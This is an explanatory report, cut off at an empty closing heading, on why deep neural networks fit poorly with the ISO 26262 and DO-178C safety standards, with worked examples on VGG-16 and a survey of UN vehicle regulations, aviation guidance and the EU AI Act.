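# Neural Network Architecture and Safety Certification: What Automotive and Avionics Standards Require and Why Deep Networks Struggle to Comply

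## What does "architecture" mean for a neural network and for a safety standard?

Modern cars and aircraft rely on software for functions whose failure can injure or kill people, and engineers write that software to published safety standards. The main ones are ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for airborne software. Neither is a law, but both carry legal weight in practice. They set out how to plan, write, check and test a program. They also contain design guidance, which is rules or recommendations on how to structure software and write its code, such as keeping components small and tying each one to a stated requirement.

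Over roughly the past decade, engineers have also turned to deep neural networks, mainly to find pedestrians, vehicles and lane markings in camera images. A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Standards for hand-written programs fit it badly, and some of the confusion about why arises because people who design networks and people who write safety standards mean different things by "architecture".

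### What a layer computes

A neural network turns one set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It does this in a series of steps called layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls a network deep if it has more than one layer between input and output.

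Image recognition relies heavily on convolutional layers. Stanford's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* go through those of VGG-16, a network with which Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman came second in a 2014 image-recognition contest. The second layer of VGG-16 takes in 64 grids of numbers, called channels, each 224 by 224, and outputs 64 channels of the same size.

The layer has 64 filters, one for each output channel. Each filter is a block of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 numbers, called weights. To compute one output value, the computer places the filter over a 3 × 3 patch of the input, across all 64 channels, multiplies each of the 576 values there by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and then adds one more number, the filter's bias. It then moves the filter one position and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole grid.

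An activation function comes next. VGG-16 uses ReLU, max(0, *x*), which turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a step like this, any stack of convolutions would reduce to one weighted sum of the input, and extra layers would add nothing.

So the layer has 64 × 576 = 36,864 weights, and the 64 biases bring the total to 36,928. Engineers often call all of these numbers "weights", including the biases, which is convenient because training sets them all in the same way. The layer performs about 1.85 billion multiplications per photograph. VGG-16 has 138 million weights, about 103 million of them in one layer near the end.

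Developers use an algorithm to set these numbers rather than choosing them by hand. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, supervised learning. Developers collect examples and label each with the answer they want, such as whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, adjusts every weight a little in that direction, and repeats the process many times.

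A network that does well on its training examples can still fail on new ones because it has fitted accidental details of the training set. This is called overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues compare it to a student who memorises the practice questions and then does badly in the exam. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples as a test set. According to *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, named this way of making programs "Software 2.0", since engineers no longer spell out all the behaviour in source code.

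### Two senses of one word

A network's architecture is its layers, their sizes, how they connect, and the activation function that follows each, all of which its developers choose before training starts. In the simplest case, according to the Stanford notes, an architecture is a list of layers. A small image classifier might consist of a convolution, a ReLU, a pooling layer that shrinks the grids, and a final layer that computes the scores.

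Such a list does not specify what the network will learn to do. A network trained on photographs labelled "cat" and "dog" sorts cats from dogs. A network with the same layers and the same code, trained on street scenes labelled "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", detects pedestrians. A given function also does not require a particular architecture. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* notes that several combinations of architecture and weights typically yield the same function, and the Stanford notes give an example. Any convolutional layer has an equivalent "fully connected" layer, in which every output can depend on every input, with a huge table of weights that are mostly zero.

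In ISO 26262, by contrast, software architecture means the components of a program and their interactions, arranged in a hierarchy. A driver-assistance program might have one component that detects lane markings, another that plans a path, and a third that turns the path into steering commands. Developers assigned each component its function and can say what it is. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives two reasons why this structure matters for safety. A human assessor can understand a complex system piece by piece, and analysts can prove properties of each component separately and then combine the proofs.

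A network's list of layers does none of this. Salay and colleagues write that because training "implements" the required function, the network architecture is closer to a "generic execution layer", which runs whatever weights it receives.

The phrase is a good one but slightly overstated, because architecture does constrain what training can produce. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere in the image, which builds in the assumption that a feature useful in one place is useful in another. According to the Stanford notes, sharing weights in this way reduces the first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the same contest in 2012, from 105,705,600 parameters to 34,944. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, themselves recommend convolutional networks where a classification must not depend on an object's position in the picture. But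 an architecture that suits images in general is still far from one that finds pedestrians, and training determines which of the functions it allows the network will compute.

A trained network may develop something like a software architecture of its own. *The New Associationism* (2026) cites evidence that, at least in vision, successive layers encode increasingly abstract features, from edges and textures to parts of objects. Salay and colleagues accept that people may be able to extract such units from a trained model, but object that the units emerge from training and are unstable. Retraining the network on a slightly different set of examples can change its internal structure arbitrarily. Even with the same examples, training can produce a network that behaves similarly but has a very different structure. After retraining, an assessor would have to work out again what the parts of the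 network do.

Most safety proposals keep the two architectures separate by making the network one component of a conventional program. In end-to-end learning, by contrast, a single network maps raw sensor data to steering commands. Salay and colleagues report that Bojarski and colleagues trained such a network, with no separate lane detection or path planning. The program around a network like this has almost no software architecture to assess.

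### The V-model

In ISO 26262, software architecture is one step in a longer sequence called the V-model, after its shape in diagrams. Engineers first list the hazards, which are events or states of the vehicle that could lead to a crash. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of following another vehicle too closely. The engineers set a safety goal for each hazard, then refine it into increasingly specific requirements until some concern only the software.

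The team works down the left arm of the V, turning the software requirements into an architecture, the architecture into a design for each unit (the smallest component), and the unit designs into code. Engineers check each step against the one above it. They then work up the right arm, testing the units, then the units working together, and finally the whole program against the safety requirements at the top. The resulting documents should trace any safety-related piece of code back to the hazard it helps prevent. This traceability is central to the safety case, or assurance argument, which is the documented reasoning and evidence that the system is acceptably safe. DO-178C uses the same approach, with its own levels of requirements and strict rules for tracing code to them.

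All of this assumes that someone can write a complete specification of what each component should do. That is hard work for a braking controller, and Salay and Czarnecki doubt that anyone can do it for a component that has to recognise a pedestrian. The developers of such a component have a training set instead of a specification.

### Why standards look at the process

For the most dangerous functions, a safety standard cannot simply set a maximum failure rate and leave the manufacturer to measure it, because nobody can run enough tests. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) quotes the aviation requirement that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. That lifetime may be 100 million to a billion flights, but there might be only a thousand flight tests before certification. *The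 Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, at NASA) concluded that statistical methods would require exorbitant amounts of testing, and *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) found that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that where they can, those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He thinks engineers are unlikely to be able to quantify it in all cases, so he does not expect standards to require it.

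The standards judge a program by how it was developed. Salay and Czarnecki summarize the reasoning in ISO 26262 as the principle that developing software with adequate rigour reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) similarly describes DO-178 as evaluating software through properties of its development process.

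Why should a careful process tell us anything about crashes? Rushby and colleagues offer an answer. Let *p* be the probability that the software has no faults at all of the kind that could cause a serious failure, and let *q* be the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have such a fault. The probability of getting through *n* flights without failure is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*n*

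The second term shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the first never changes. Suppose *p* is 0.99 and *q* is one in a million. A thousand test flights would almost certainly show nothing wrong even if the fault were there. After 100 million flights the second term is effectively zero, but the probability of a clean record is still 0.99, all of it from confidence that the program had no faults to begin with. On this account, the reviews and documents exist to raise *p*. Flight experience helps with the second term. Certifiers need enough confidence for the first six months with a few aircraft, and those months then support the next six with a larger fleet.

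Rushby and colleagues call this the first scientific explanation of how certification in commercial aviation works, but it is still a proposal. They give no established value for *p*, and suggest finding one by asking certifiers or by counting systems that have never failed. If they are even roughly right, neural networks have a problem. Salay and colleagues observe that a trained model normally has some error rate, and that engineers must assume it will fail from time to time. If some of those errors can cause a serious accident, *p* is zero and only the decaying term remains.

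### ASIL and DAL

Rigour costs money, so both industries scale it to the danger. ISO 26262 does this with the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. As Borg and colleagues explain, analysts assign a level from A, the lowest, to D, the highest, based on the probability of exposure to the hazard, the driver's ability to control the situation and the severity of the possible outcome. Anything below A is labelled QM, for quality management, and needs only the company's normal quality process. The safety goal takes on the level of its hazard, and so do the requirements that engineers derive from the goal. Tables in the standard recommend methods for each level, so the assessment of a traffic hazard affects how thoroughly engineers must test a particular unit of code.

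Avionics has the Design Assurance Level, or DAL, whose letters run in the opposite order to ASIL's: at level A a failure would be catastrophic, and at level E it would have no effect on safety. DO-178C attaches a number of objectives to each level. Rushby and colleagues count 71 for A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D, so the largest increase is from D to C, and A has only two more than B. The developers of an ASIL D or DAL A program had to do more work and show more evidence, but neither scale measures how often a program fails.

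### What design rules are for

Design guidance makes it possible to collect that evidence. Salay and Czarnecki sort the 83 software methods in ISO 26262 by purpose. They say the coding guidelines promote consistency and comprehension, while the practices for architecture and unit design help "to manage complexity". These practices prevent some faults directly, because people make fewer mistakes in code that they can follow. They also make the code easier to check, and Salay and Czarnecki regard checking and testing as the "heart and soul" of the whole approach. At NASA's Langley centre, Johnson and Butler made the same point about mathematical proof in *Design for Validation*. They argued that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it, and that reliability analysis is tractable only if the number of interacting components stays low.

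In a neural network, the part of the program that people can read is separate from the part that determines what it does. The code for the 3 × 3 convolution above is a handful of nested loops that multiply, add, and replace negative results with zero. A programmer can write it as a short, clear function, a reviewer can confirm that every line is right, and a single image will exercise nearly all of it. But whether the network detects a pedestrian at dusk depends on 36,928 numbers in that layer and millions more in the others, and a reviewer cannot tell from reading them whether it will. This is why *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) concludes that the code reviews and code-coverage tests in ISO 26262 "miss the target" for machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki tried to quantify the loss. They took the verification and testing methods that the standard recommends, counted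 the highly recommended ones double, and asked how many would still apply if engineers had a full specification but could not interpret the implementation. By this count, 97 per cent of the testing methods would still apply, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods, in which people inspect the design and code themselves.

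## How does a design rule in a standard become binding?

ISO 26262 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, and DO-178C from RTCA, an American non-profit that develops aviation standards. Both bodies are non-governmental and cannot make law. Their design rules gain force because a law imposes a general duty of safety, an authority or court must decide whether a particular product meets it, and following the standard counts as evidence that it does. Aviation authorities have written this link into official guidance. The link is looser for cars, and in the United States no authority checks the car before sale.

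### Aircraft: from airworthiness rule to objective table

To sell a new type of airliner, a manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. To get one, it must show that the design meets a long list of airworthiness rules. For large aeroplanes, the most important rule for software is numbered 25.1309 in both the US and the EU. The rule covers systems of every kind and requires, among other things, that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable, but it does not specify how to write software.

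The two agencies fill that gap with guidance. The FAA's Advisory Circular 20-115D and EASA's AMC 20-115D, both from 2017, recognise DO-178C as a way of meeting the airworthiness rules for software. "AMC" stands for "acceptable means of compliance", meaning that the method is acceptable but not compulsory. A company may propose another method, but it then has to convince the authority that the method satisfies the underlying rule, which the authority has already accepted in the case of DO-178C.

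The software's DAL then determines which objectives the developer must meet from the ten tables in Annex A of DO-178C. Each row states one objective, such as that the software architecture is compatible with the high-level requirements, or that the tests have exercised every statement in the code. Marks in the columns for levels A to D show whether the objective applies at each level and whether someone other than the author of the work must do the checking. Where a cell is blank, the developer decides whether to meet the objective. The objective to exercise every statement applies at levels A, B and C, but not at D.

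DO-178C is written as guidance, so it avoids "shall" and "must". It becomes binding when a company commits to it. Early in a project, the developer gives the certification authority a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which states the software's level and the methods the developer will use. A developer that names DO-178C in the plan must meet every objective for the software's level. DO-178C describes activities for meeting each objective, but the developer may use an alternative method if the plan describes it and explains why it satisfies the objectives. The developer of a neural network may therefore argue for a new kind of evidence, but must still meet the same objectives.

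If a design is so novel that the airworthiness rules do not adequately cover it, the authority can write special conditions for that one aircraft type. These bind the manufacturer in the same way as the rules.

### Cars: type approval and the safety audit

Europe also requires approval before sale. The European Union (2024) defines type-approval as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the relevant administrative provisions and technical requirements. Many of those requirements come from UN Regulations. Countries adopt these regulations under a 1958 agreement and recognise one another's approvals.

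A track test can measure a car's stopping distance, but it provides little evidence about software that must handle endless different situations. UN Regulations on electronically controlled functions therefore add an annex that requires a safety audit. Regulation No. 79, on steering, has such an annex, and Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without driver intervention, has a more demanding version. The text published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets out the procedure in detail.

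The manufacturer first gives the authority a documentation package. It covers what the system does, its units and the signals between them, and the safety concept, meaning the measures that keep the system safe when a part fails and when everything works as designed. The manufacturer may keep confidential hazard analyses on its own premises but must open them for inspection.

The authority then assesses whether the system is free from "unreasonable risk", defined as a higher overall risk than that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. It makes spot checks on selected hazards to see whether the argument is logical and the design implements it. It also audits the company's processes, including those for managing requirements, testing software and tracking failures. Finally, it tests selected functions on a track and checks the car's behaviour in real traffic. The confidential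 material must stay available for ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

UN Regulation No. 171, on assistance systems that leave the driver in charge, has a similar audit and defines its verbs with unusual care. Where the text uses "the system shall", any failure is non-compliance. "Shall aim to" marks a requirement that outside disturbances may sometimes prevent the system from meeting. "Shall be designed to" marks one that performance tests cannot fully verify, so the authority must also assess the design. A manufacturer that misses a requirement of either weaker kind must show the authority why, and how the system remains free from unreasonable risk.

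The last form is awkward for a neural network. An authority can assess a conventional controller's design by studying its control strategy, but Salay and Czarnecki's count of inspection methods suggested that people learn much less from examining the implementation of a pedestrian detector.

### Where ISO 26262 comes in

Nothing in this procedure obliges a manufacturer to follow ISO 26262. According to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the standard is not directly legally binding, although the industry treats it as state of the art. The magazine adds that the lane-keeping regulation, Regulation No. 157, names ISO 26262 but does not mandate it. The regulation requires auditors to be competent as ISO 26262 assessors. This probably matters a good deal in practice, because a manufacturer that worked another way would have to explain its approach to auditors trained in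 the standard. The regulation also requires manufacturers to arrange, for example by contract, that their suppliers' safety management meets most of the same requirements.

In ISO 26262, how binding a rule is depends on its wording and where it appears in the standard. A sentence with "shall" is a requirement. A company that claims to comply must meet it unless the company can show that the requirement does not apply to its project, or can give a reason for departing from it that is accepted when assessed.

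The standard lists most software design methods in tables that grade them by ASIL. A double plus means "highly recommended", a single plus means "recommended", and a small circle means no recommendation for or against. Strong cohesion, which roughly means that each component does one job, is recommended at ASIL A and highly recommended from B upwards.

Even a method marked with a double plus is not mandatory. When a table presents its rows as alternatives, as the one with cohesion does, the developer chooses a suitable combination and should prefer the more strongly recommended methods. When the rows form a list to apply in full, the developer may still replace one with a method from outside the table. In both cases, the developer must explain why the chosen methods satisfy the requirement that the table supports. For software architecture, that requirement includes making the design comprehensible,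 simple and verifiable. A team with a neural network can therefore depart from the recommended methods without breaking the standard, but it must explain in writing how a component with millions of trained weights has those qualities.

Whether an annex is binding depends on the document. An annex to a UN Regulation is as binding as the rest of the text. ISO labels each annex "normative" or "informative", and an informative annex can explain or give examples but cannot add a requirement. In the software part of ISO 26262, the annex on configurable software is normative and the annex on model-based development is informative.

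### The 2026 rules on automated driving

The newest UN rules give even less prominence to fixed methods. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026, and that the draft relies on a safety case rather than on a single performance figure. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, similarly told the UN's vehicle forum that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

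The forum's vote adopted the UN rules for fully autonomous vehicles but did not bring the version for type-approval countries into force. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the adoption to 24 June, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also reported the rules as approved. The type-approval version, Regulation No. [185], is still a draft in a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, which gives governments six months to object. It becomes law at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement disagree, so nobody can obtain an approval under it before late January 2027.

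Governments are also preparing a guidance document with explanations and examples. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it supports implementation "without introducing new obligations", but like AMC 20-115D, it could still shape what authorities expect.

Under this approach, a company that uses a neural network does not have to make the network fit design rules written for other software, since the safety case can rest on any persuasive evidence. But a safety case has no equivalent of Annex A, where a developer can look up in advance which objectives it has to meet.

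### The United States: self-certification for cars

In the United States, an airliner needs the FAA's approval, but carmakers can sell a car without government approval if they certify that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, as the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can buy and test cars, investigate defects and order recalls, but it does not review a car's software before the car goes on sale.

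Federal standards mostly set performance requirements. For example, NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking sets test speeds at which a car must avoid hitting a pedestrian dummy, in daylight and in the dark, but lets the manufacturer use any kind of detector. ISO 26262 is therefore voluntary in the United States. It is most likely to matter after a crash, when a court asks whether the company took reasonable care.

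The 2026 rules include a parallel text for countries like the United States, a Global Technical Regulation under a separate 1998 agreement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car industry's representative welcomed this as a bridge between "different certification regimes". The link is fairly weak, because a country that votes for the text must put it through its own rule-making process but does not have to adopt it.

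### The EU AI Act reaches cars and aircraft through other laws

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, set out in Chapter III, Section 2. An AI system is high-risk if, among other cases, it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I.

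Annex I has two parts, however. Makers of products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, must meet those requirements directly. Cars and aircraft are in Section B. Under the Act as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to Section B products. A few provisions on supervised test environments will also apply once sector law has incorporated the Act's requirements.

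Most of Articles 102 to 112 of the EU AI Act amend other laws. Article 108 amends the EU's civil aviation regulation, and Articles 107 and 109 amend vehicle type-approval law. Each adds a nearly identical sentence requiring the European Commission to take the Chapter III requirements "into account" when it adopts further rules on AI safety components. Because this duty falls on the Commission, a carmaker with a pedestrian-detection network has no obligations under Chapter III itself until the Commission changes the vehicle rules.

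The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed this arrangement in several ways:

- It added the "into account" sentence to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. The site *euaiact.com* calls this "a technical correction" in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, and for software on board an aircraft it probably changes little, because Article 108 already covered airworthiness.
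- The new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world testing of AI in Section B products.
- Systems used solely for assistance or convenience no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A lane-keeping network sold as a comfort feature would presumably still count, since people can die if it steers badly.
- The high-risk duties for products under Annex I now start on 2 August 2028, a delay of *Digital Omnibus on AI*'s "12 months". Cars and aircraft gain little from this, because most of those duties never applied to them directly.

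The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but on tighter terms than those for vehicles. For machinery, the Commission must adopt rules that ensure the AI Act's requirements "are reflected", and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions for aviation set no such date and use weaker wording than "reflected". According to a recital, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, sector laws are to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

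EASA's terms of reference for its rule-making on AI, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the EU regulation on initial airworthiness among the texts to amend, along with the related certification specifications and means of compliance. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. The trade site Aviación al Día reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual fields of aviation. If EASA finishes this work, the AI Act will reach developers of airborne networks much as DO-178C does, through specifications with an accepted means of meeting them.

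### What the laws contain about network architecture

None of these laws limits a network's layers, their sizes, their connections or its activation functions. Where the word "architecture" appears, it nearly always refers to the structure of the system or its software, not of the neural network. The UNECE text of Regulation No. 157 requires that "the outline architecture shall be explained" for the system's software, and the UN regulation on driver assistance uses the same words. Both define "units" as the smallest divisions of the system considered in the audit, so on a plain reading a manufacturer could draw its perception network as a single labelled box.

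Two other provisions of Regulation No. 157 apply more directly to the network. One requires the manufacturer to list all input variables and describe how each "affects system behaviour". This is simple for a wheel-speed sensor, but for a camera image of a million pixels, the manufacturer can describe what the image is for, not what each pixel does. The other requires the manufacturer to document the data processing if the system uses "continuous learning algorithms", so it would not cover a network whose weights are fixed before the car leaves the factory.

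The AI Act mentions network architecture in Annex XI, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to document each model's architecture and number of parameters. Annex XI limits neither, and it does not apply to a pedestrian detector built for one task. For high-risk systems, Annex IV requires a description of the system architecture, meaning how the software components build on or feed into each other. The European Union's Omnibus mentions architecture in a ban on AI that produces intimate images without consent, where a system's architecture is one of the features that can make such output foreseeable. Any limit on the layers of a network in a car or an aircraft would have to come from a standard, from guidance such as EASA's, or from the developer's own safety case.

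## Which design rules in the automotive standard ISO 26262 can a neural network meet?

Part 6 of ISO 26262 contains the design rules for car software. The second edition, from 2018, is still the baseline for production cars, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), and requires evidence about individual software components as well as the whole system. Part 6 lists nine principles for software architecture and ten for unit design. A convolutional pedestrian detector can meet most of these nineteen rules, but a detector that missed every pedestrian could also meet many of them.

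### Nine principles for software architecture

Salay and colleagues assessed Part 6 in 2017, and Salay and Czarnecki did so again in 2018. Both assessments assume that programmers write the architecture and that a network implements only a single component, so neither applies the architectural principles to the inside of a network. An assessor can still check a network against each principle, first as one component of a program and then as a program whose components are its layers. An example is a detector, built on the layers of VGG-16, that takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes around pedestrians, each with a score.

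An appropriate hierarchical structure means that large components contain smaller ones, each with its own function. Developers can easily arrange the program around the detector this way, with the detector as a single component at the lowest level. Inside the detector, VGG-16 also has a hierarchy, with 13 convolutional layers grouped into five blocks. But nobody assigned a function to each block, so an assessor cannot check whether each one does what it should.

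Part 6 also calls for components of restricted size and complexity but sets no numerical limit. The detector has few lines of code but a very large number of weights. Reading VGG-16's 138 million weights at one per second would take more than four years. Salay and colleagues point out that the size limits and the cohesion rule are meant to stop developers from putting a whole program into one component. They add that these rules are hard to apply to a network because an assessor who cannot see how a model works cannot judge its complexity.

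Small interfaces are easy to show when the whole network counts as one component, since it takes in one image and returns a short list of boxes. The interfaces are much larger if each layer counts as a component. VGG-16's first layer passes 64 × 224 × 224 numbers, about 3.2 million, to the second layer for every image, and none of them has a documented meaning.

Whether a detector has strong cohesion depends on what counts as one job. A network that only finds pedestrians passes if finding pedestrians is considered one job. Developers often train a single network to find pedestrians, read signs and mark lanes, because the tasks can share early layers and save computing time. That network would look much less cohesive, although it might detect pedestrians just as well.

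Loose coupling lets engineers change one component without touching the others. A neural network is loosely coupled to the rest of the program as long as each new version keeps the same inputs and outputs. The layers inside the network are not loosely coupled, because training adjusts them all together and each layer's weights suit the outputs of the layers before it. If a developer trained VGG-16 twice on the same photographs, from different random starting weights, and then moved the second layer of one copy into the other, the hybrid would almost certainly produce nonsense, even though the two layers have the same size and run the same code.

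The other four principles concern how software shares a computer with other software, and a network can meet these in substance:

- Appropriate scheduling means that each task finishes on time. A convolution takes the same number of multiplications for an empty road as for a busy one, so its running time barely varies. The step after the network, which removes duplicate boxes, is less regular. It takes longer when there are many candidate boxes, which tends to be when the street is full of people. Developers can cap the number of candidates, but then they have to show that the cap does not drop anyone.
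- Restricted use of interrupts is easy, because the arithmetic needs none. An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor stop what it is doing and attend to something else.
- Spatial isolation means that one component cannot overwrite another's memory. This probably matters more for a network than for most software. If a stray write changes a weight, the program carries on running normally with a slightly different detector.
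- Management of shared resources matters because a large network takes up much of the computer's memory and processing time, and developers have to plan how the braking and steering software will get its share.

An assessor who has checked all four has good reason to think that the network will answer on time and use the right weights, but these checks don't establish that the answer is correct.

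### Ten unit rules and one convolution

The unit design rules apply to source code, so it helps to have some. This C code computes the second layer of VGG-16, with a border of zeros already added to the input:

```
for (k = 0; k < 64; k++)
  for (r = 0; r < 224; r++)
    for (c = 0; c < 224; c++) {
      sum = bias[k];
      for (i = 0; i < 3; i++)
        for (j = 0; j < 3; j++)
          for (m = 0; m < 64; m++)
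            sum += weight[k][i][j][m] * in[r+i][c+j][m];
      out[k][r][c] = (sum > 0) ? sum : 0;
    }
```

Programmers often measure a function's complexity by counting the points where it can go two ways and adding one. The layer's code has six loops and one choice, in the line that applies ReLU, so its complexity is eight. That is below the limit of ten that Thomas McCabe suggested when he proposed the measure in 1976. The complexity would still be eight if every weight and bias were set to zero, even though the layer would then output only zeros and a detector that relies on it could no longer tell one image from another.

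The ten unit design rules give much the same result.

| Rule | The convolution code |
|---|---|
| One entry and one exit point in each function | Met: it starts at the top and returns once |
| No dynamic objects or variables, or else a test when the program creates them | Met: every array has a fixed size |
| Initialise variables | Met: `sum` starts as the filter's bias |
| No multiple use of variable names | Met |
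| Avoid global variables or justify them | Needs a justification if the weights are a global table of constants |
| Limited use of pointers | Met, although C passes arrays as pointers |
| No implicit type conversions | Met if the programmer writes out each conversion, for example from 8-bit weights to a 32-bit sum |
| No hidden data flow or control flow | Met: the code shows every read and write |
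| No unconditional jumps | Met |
| No recursion | Met |

Nothing in the right-hand column depends on the weights. The rules are still worth enforcing, because a mistake in this code would spoil every detection, and real products often run networks on large libraries much messier than ten lines of C. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (2026) describes an earlier check of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, against ISO 26262's software guidelines. The check found significant gaps, particularly in modules that rely on deep-learning libraries for graphics processors, because the makers of those libraries had not designed them for safety-critical use.

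The ten rules in Part 6 are meant to promote eight properties, including simplicity, readability, robustness, suitability for modification and testability. They do this for ordinary code, but a network's code can follow every rule while its weights have none of these properties. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists noise, certain weather conditions, and shifts or rotations of the image among the changes that can disrupt a deep network, yet the code above would be the same for a robust network and a fragile one. Networks are also harder to modify. A programmer who finds a rounding error can correct one line, but developers whose detector misses people in wheelchairs have to collect more photographs and retrain it, which may change weights throughout the network.

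The rules on describing a unit have a similar gap. According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a unit design must describe the unit's input, output, error handling and behaviour in enough detail for someone to code it. Salay and Czarnecki find that developers already use every type of notation that Part 6 lists, from natural language to diagrams of the layers and formal mathematics for the loss function. A list of layers is detailed enough to code from, but it doesn't describe the unit's behaviour, because the same layers can be trained to recognise cats and dogs or pedestrians.

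### What the two assessments counted

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software development techniques in Part 6, 34 of them at the unit level, and sorted these 34 by how well they apply to a trained component. Some, such as testing at boundary values, apply directly, mostly because they treat the component as a black box. Fault injection also applies, since a tester can break links in a network or change weights at random. Others, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together, need adapting. About 40 per cent, or thirteen or fourteen techniques, do not apply at all, and the ten unit design rules probably account for most of these.

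Their example of a rule that does not apply is the one on variable names, since a trained model has none. The convolution code does have variable names, however, and meets the rule. Both verdicts are correct, depending on whether the "unit" is the code or the trained model. A team that wants a full checklist will prefer to call the code the unit. This seems the worse choice for safety, because the completed checklist then gives the impression that someone has examined the detector as well as the code.

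ISO 26262 already covers model-based development, in which engineers draw a diagram of a controller and a tool generates the code. Borg and colleagues note that the standard partly exempts such software from its usual process requirements, and they expect neural networks to need exemptions too. But reviewers of a generated controller can read the diagram instead of the code, and a trained network has no equivalent readable document.

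Salay and colleagues found that about the same share of techniques did not apply to neural networks whether they counted all the techniques or only the recommended ones. Many of the highly recommended techniques do apply, but mostly those with that grade at the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller. They attribute the poor fit to a bias towards languages such as C and Java, in which a program is a sequence of commands. This bias also makes it hard to accept programs written in well-established functional or logic languages.

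The 2018 assessment by Salay and Czarnecki covers 83 methods. The extra eight are the topics for coding guidelines, such as style guides and strong typing. None of the eight applies directly to a trained model, and Salay and Czarnecki think only three (low complexity, unambiguous diagrams and naming conventions) could help people understand one.

The assessment also scores how much of the checking in Part 6 would survive each of two obstacles. One is the inability of people to interpret the implementation, which gave the earlier figures of 26 and 97 per cent. The other is the lack of a specification. For each ASIL *a*, the score is

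S(*a*) = Σ C(*m*) R(*m*, *a*) / Σ R(*m*, *a*)

where both sums run over the methods *m* of one type, verification or testing. C(*m*) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if it does not. R(*m*, *a*) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. Suppose there were three methods, two highly recommended and one recommended, and an obstacle ruled out one of the highly recommended ones. The score would be (2 + 1) / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. Averaged over the four ASILs, the actual results were:

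| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Full specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The scores hardly differ between ASILs. Verification still works fairly well without a specification because people can compensate for some of what is missing. Salay and Czarnecki observe that anyone doing a walkthrough of a readable pedestrian classifier could spot bad logic, since everyone knows what a pedestrian is.

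A deep pedestrian detector faces both obstacles at once, a case the table does not cover. A method that works despite both obstacles must also work despite either one alone, so the combined score can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These scores measure how many of the recommended methods remain usable, not how many dangerous faults those methods would catch. They also depend on the authors' own judgment of which methods remain usable.

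Both assessments used the 2011 edition of the standard, which the 2018 edition replaced (ISO, 2018). The changes probably affect the counts only slightly. The new edition added spatial isolation and the management of shared resources to the seven principles for software architecture, and both suit networks reasonably well. There are still ten unit design rules. Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook for the company's code-generation tools, shows that the 2018 clauses on architecture and unit design have the same numbers and titles as before.

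### Why "recognise a pedestrian" resists specification

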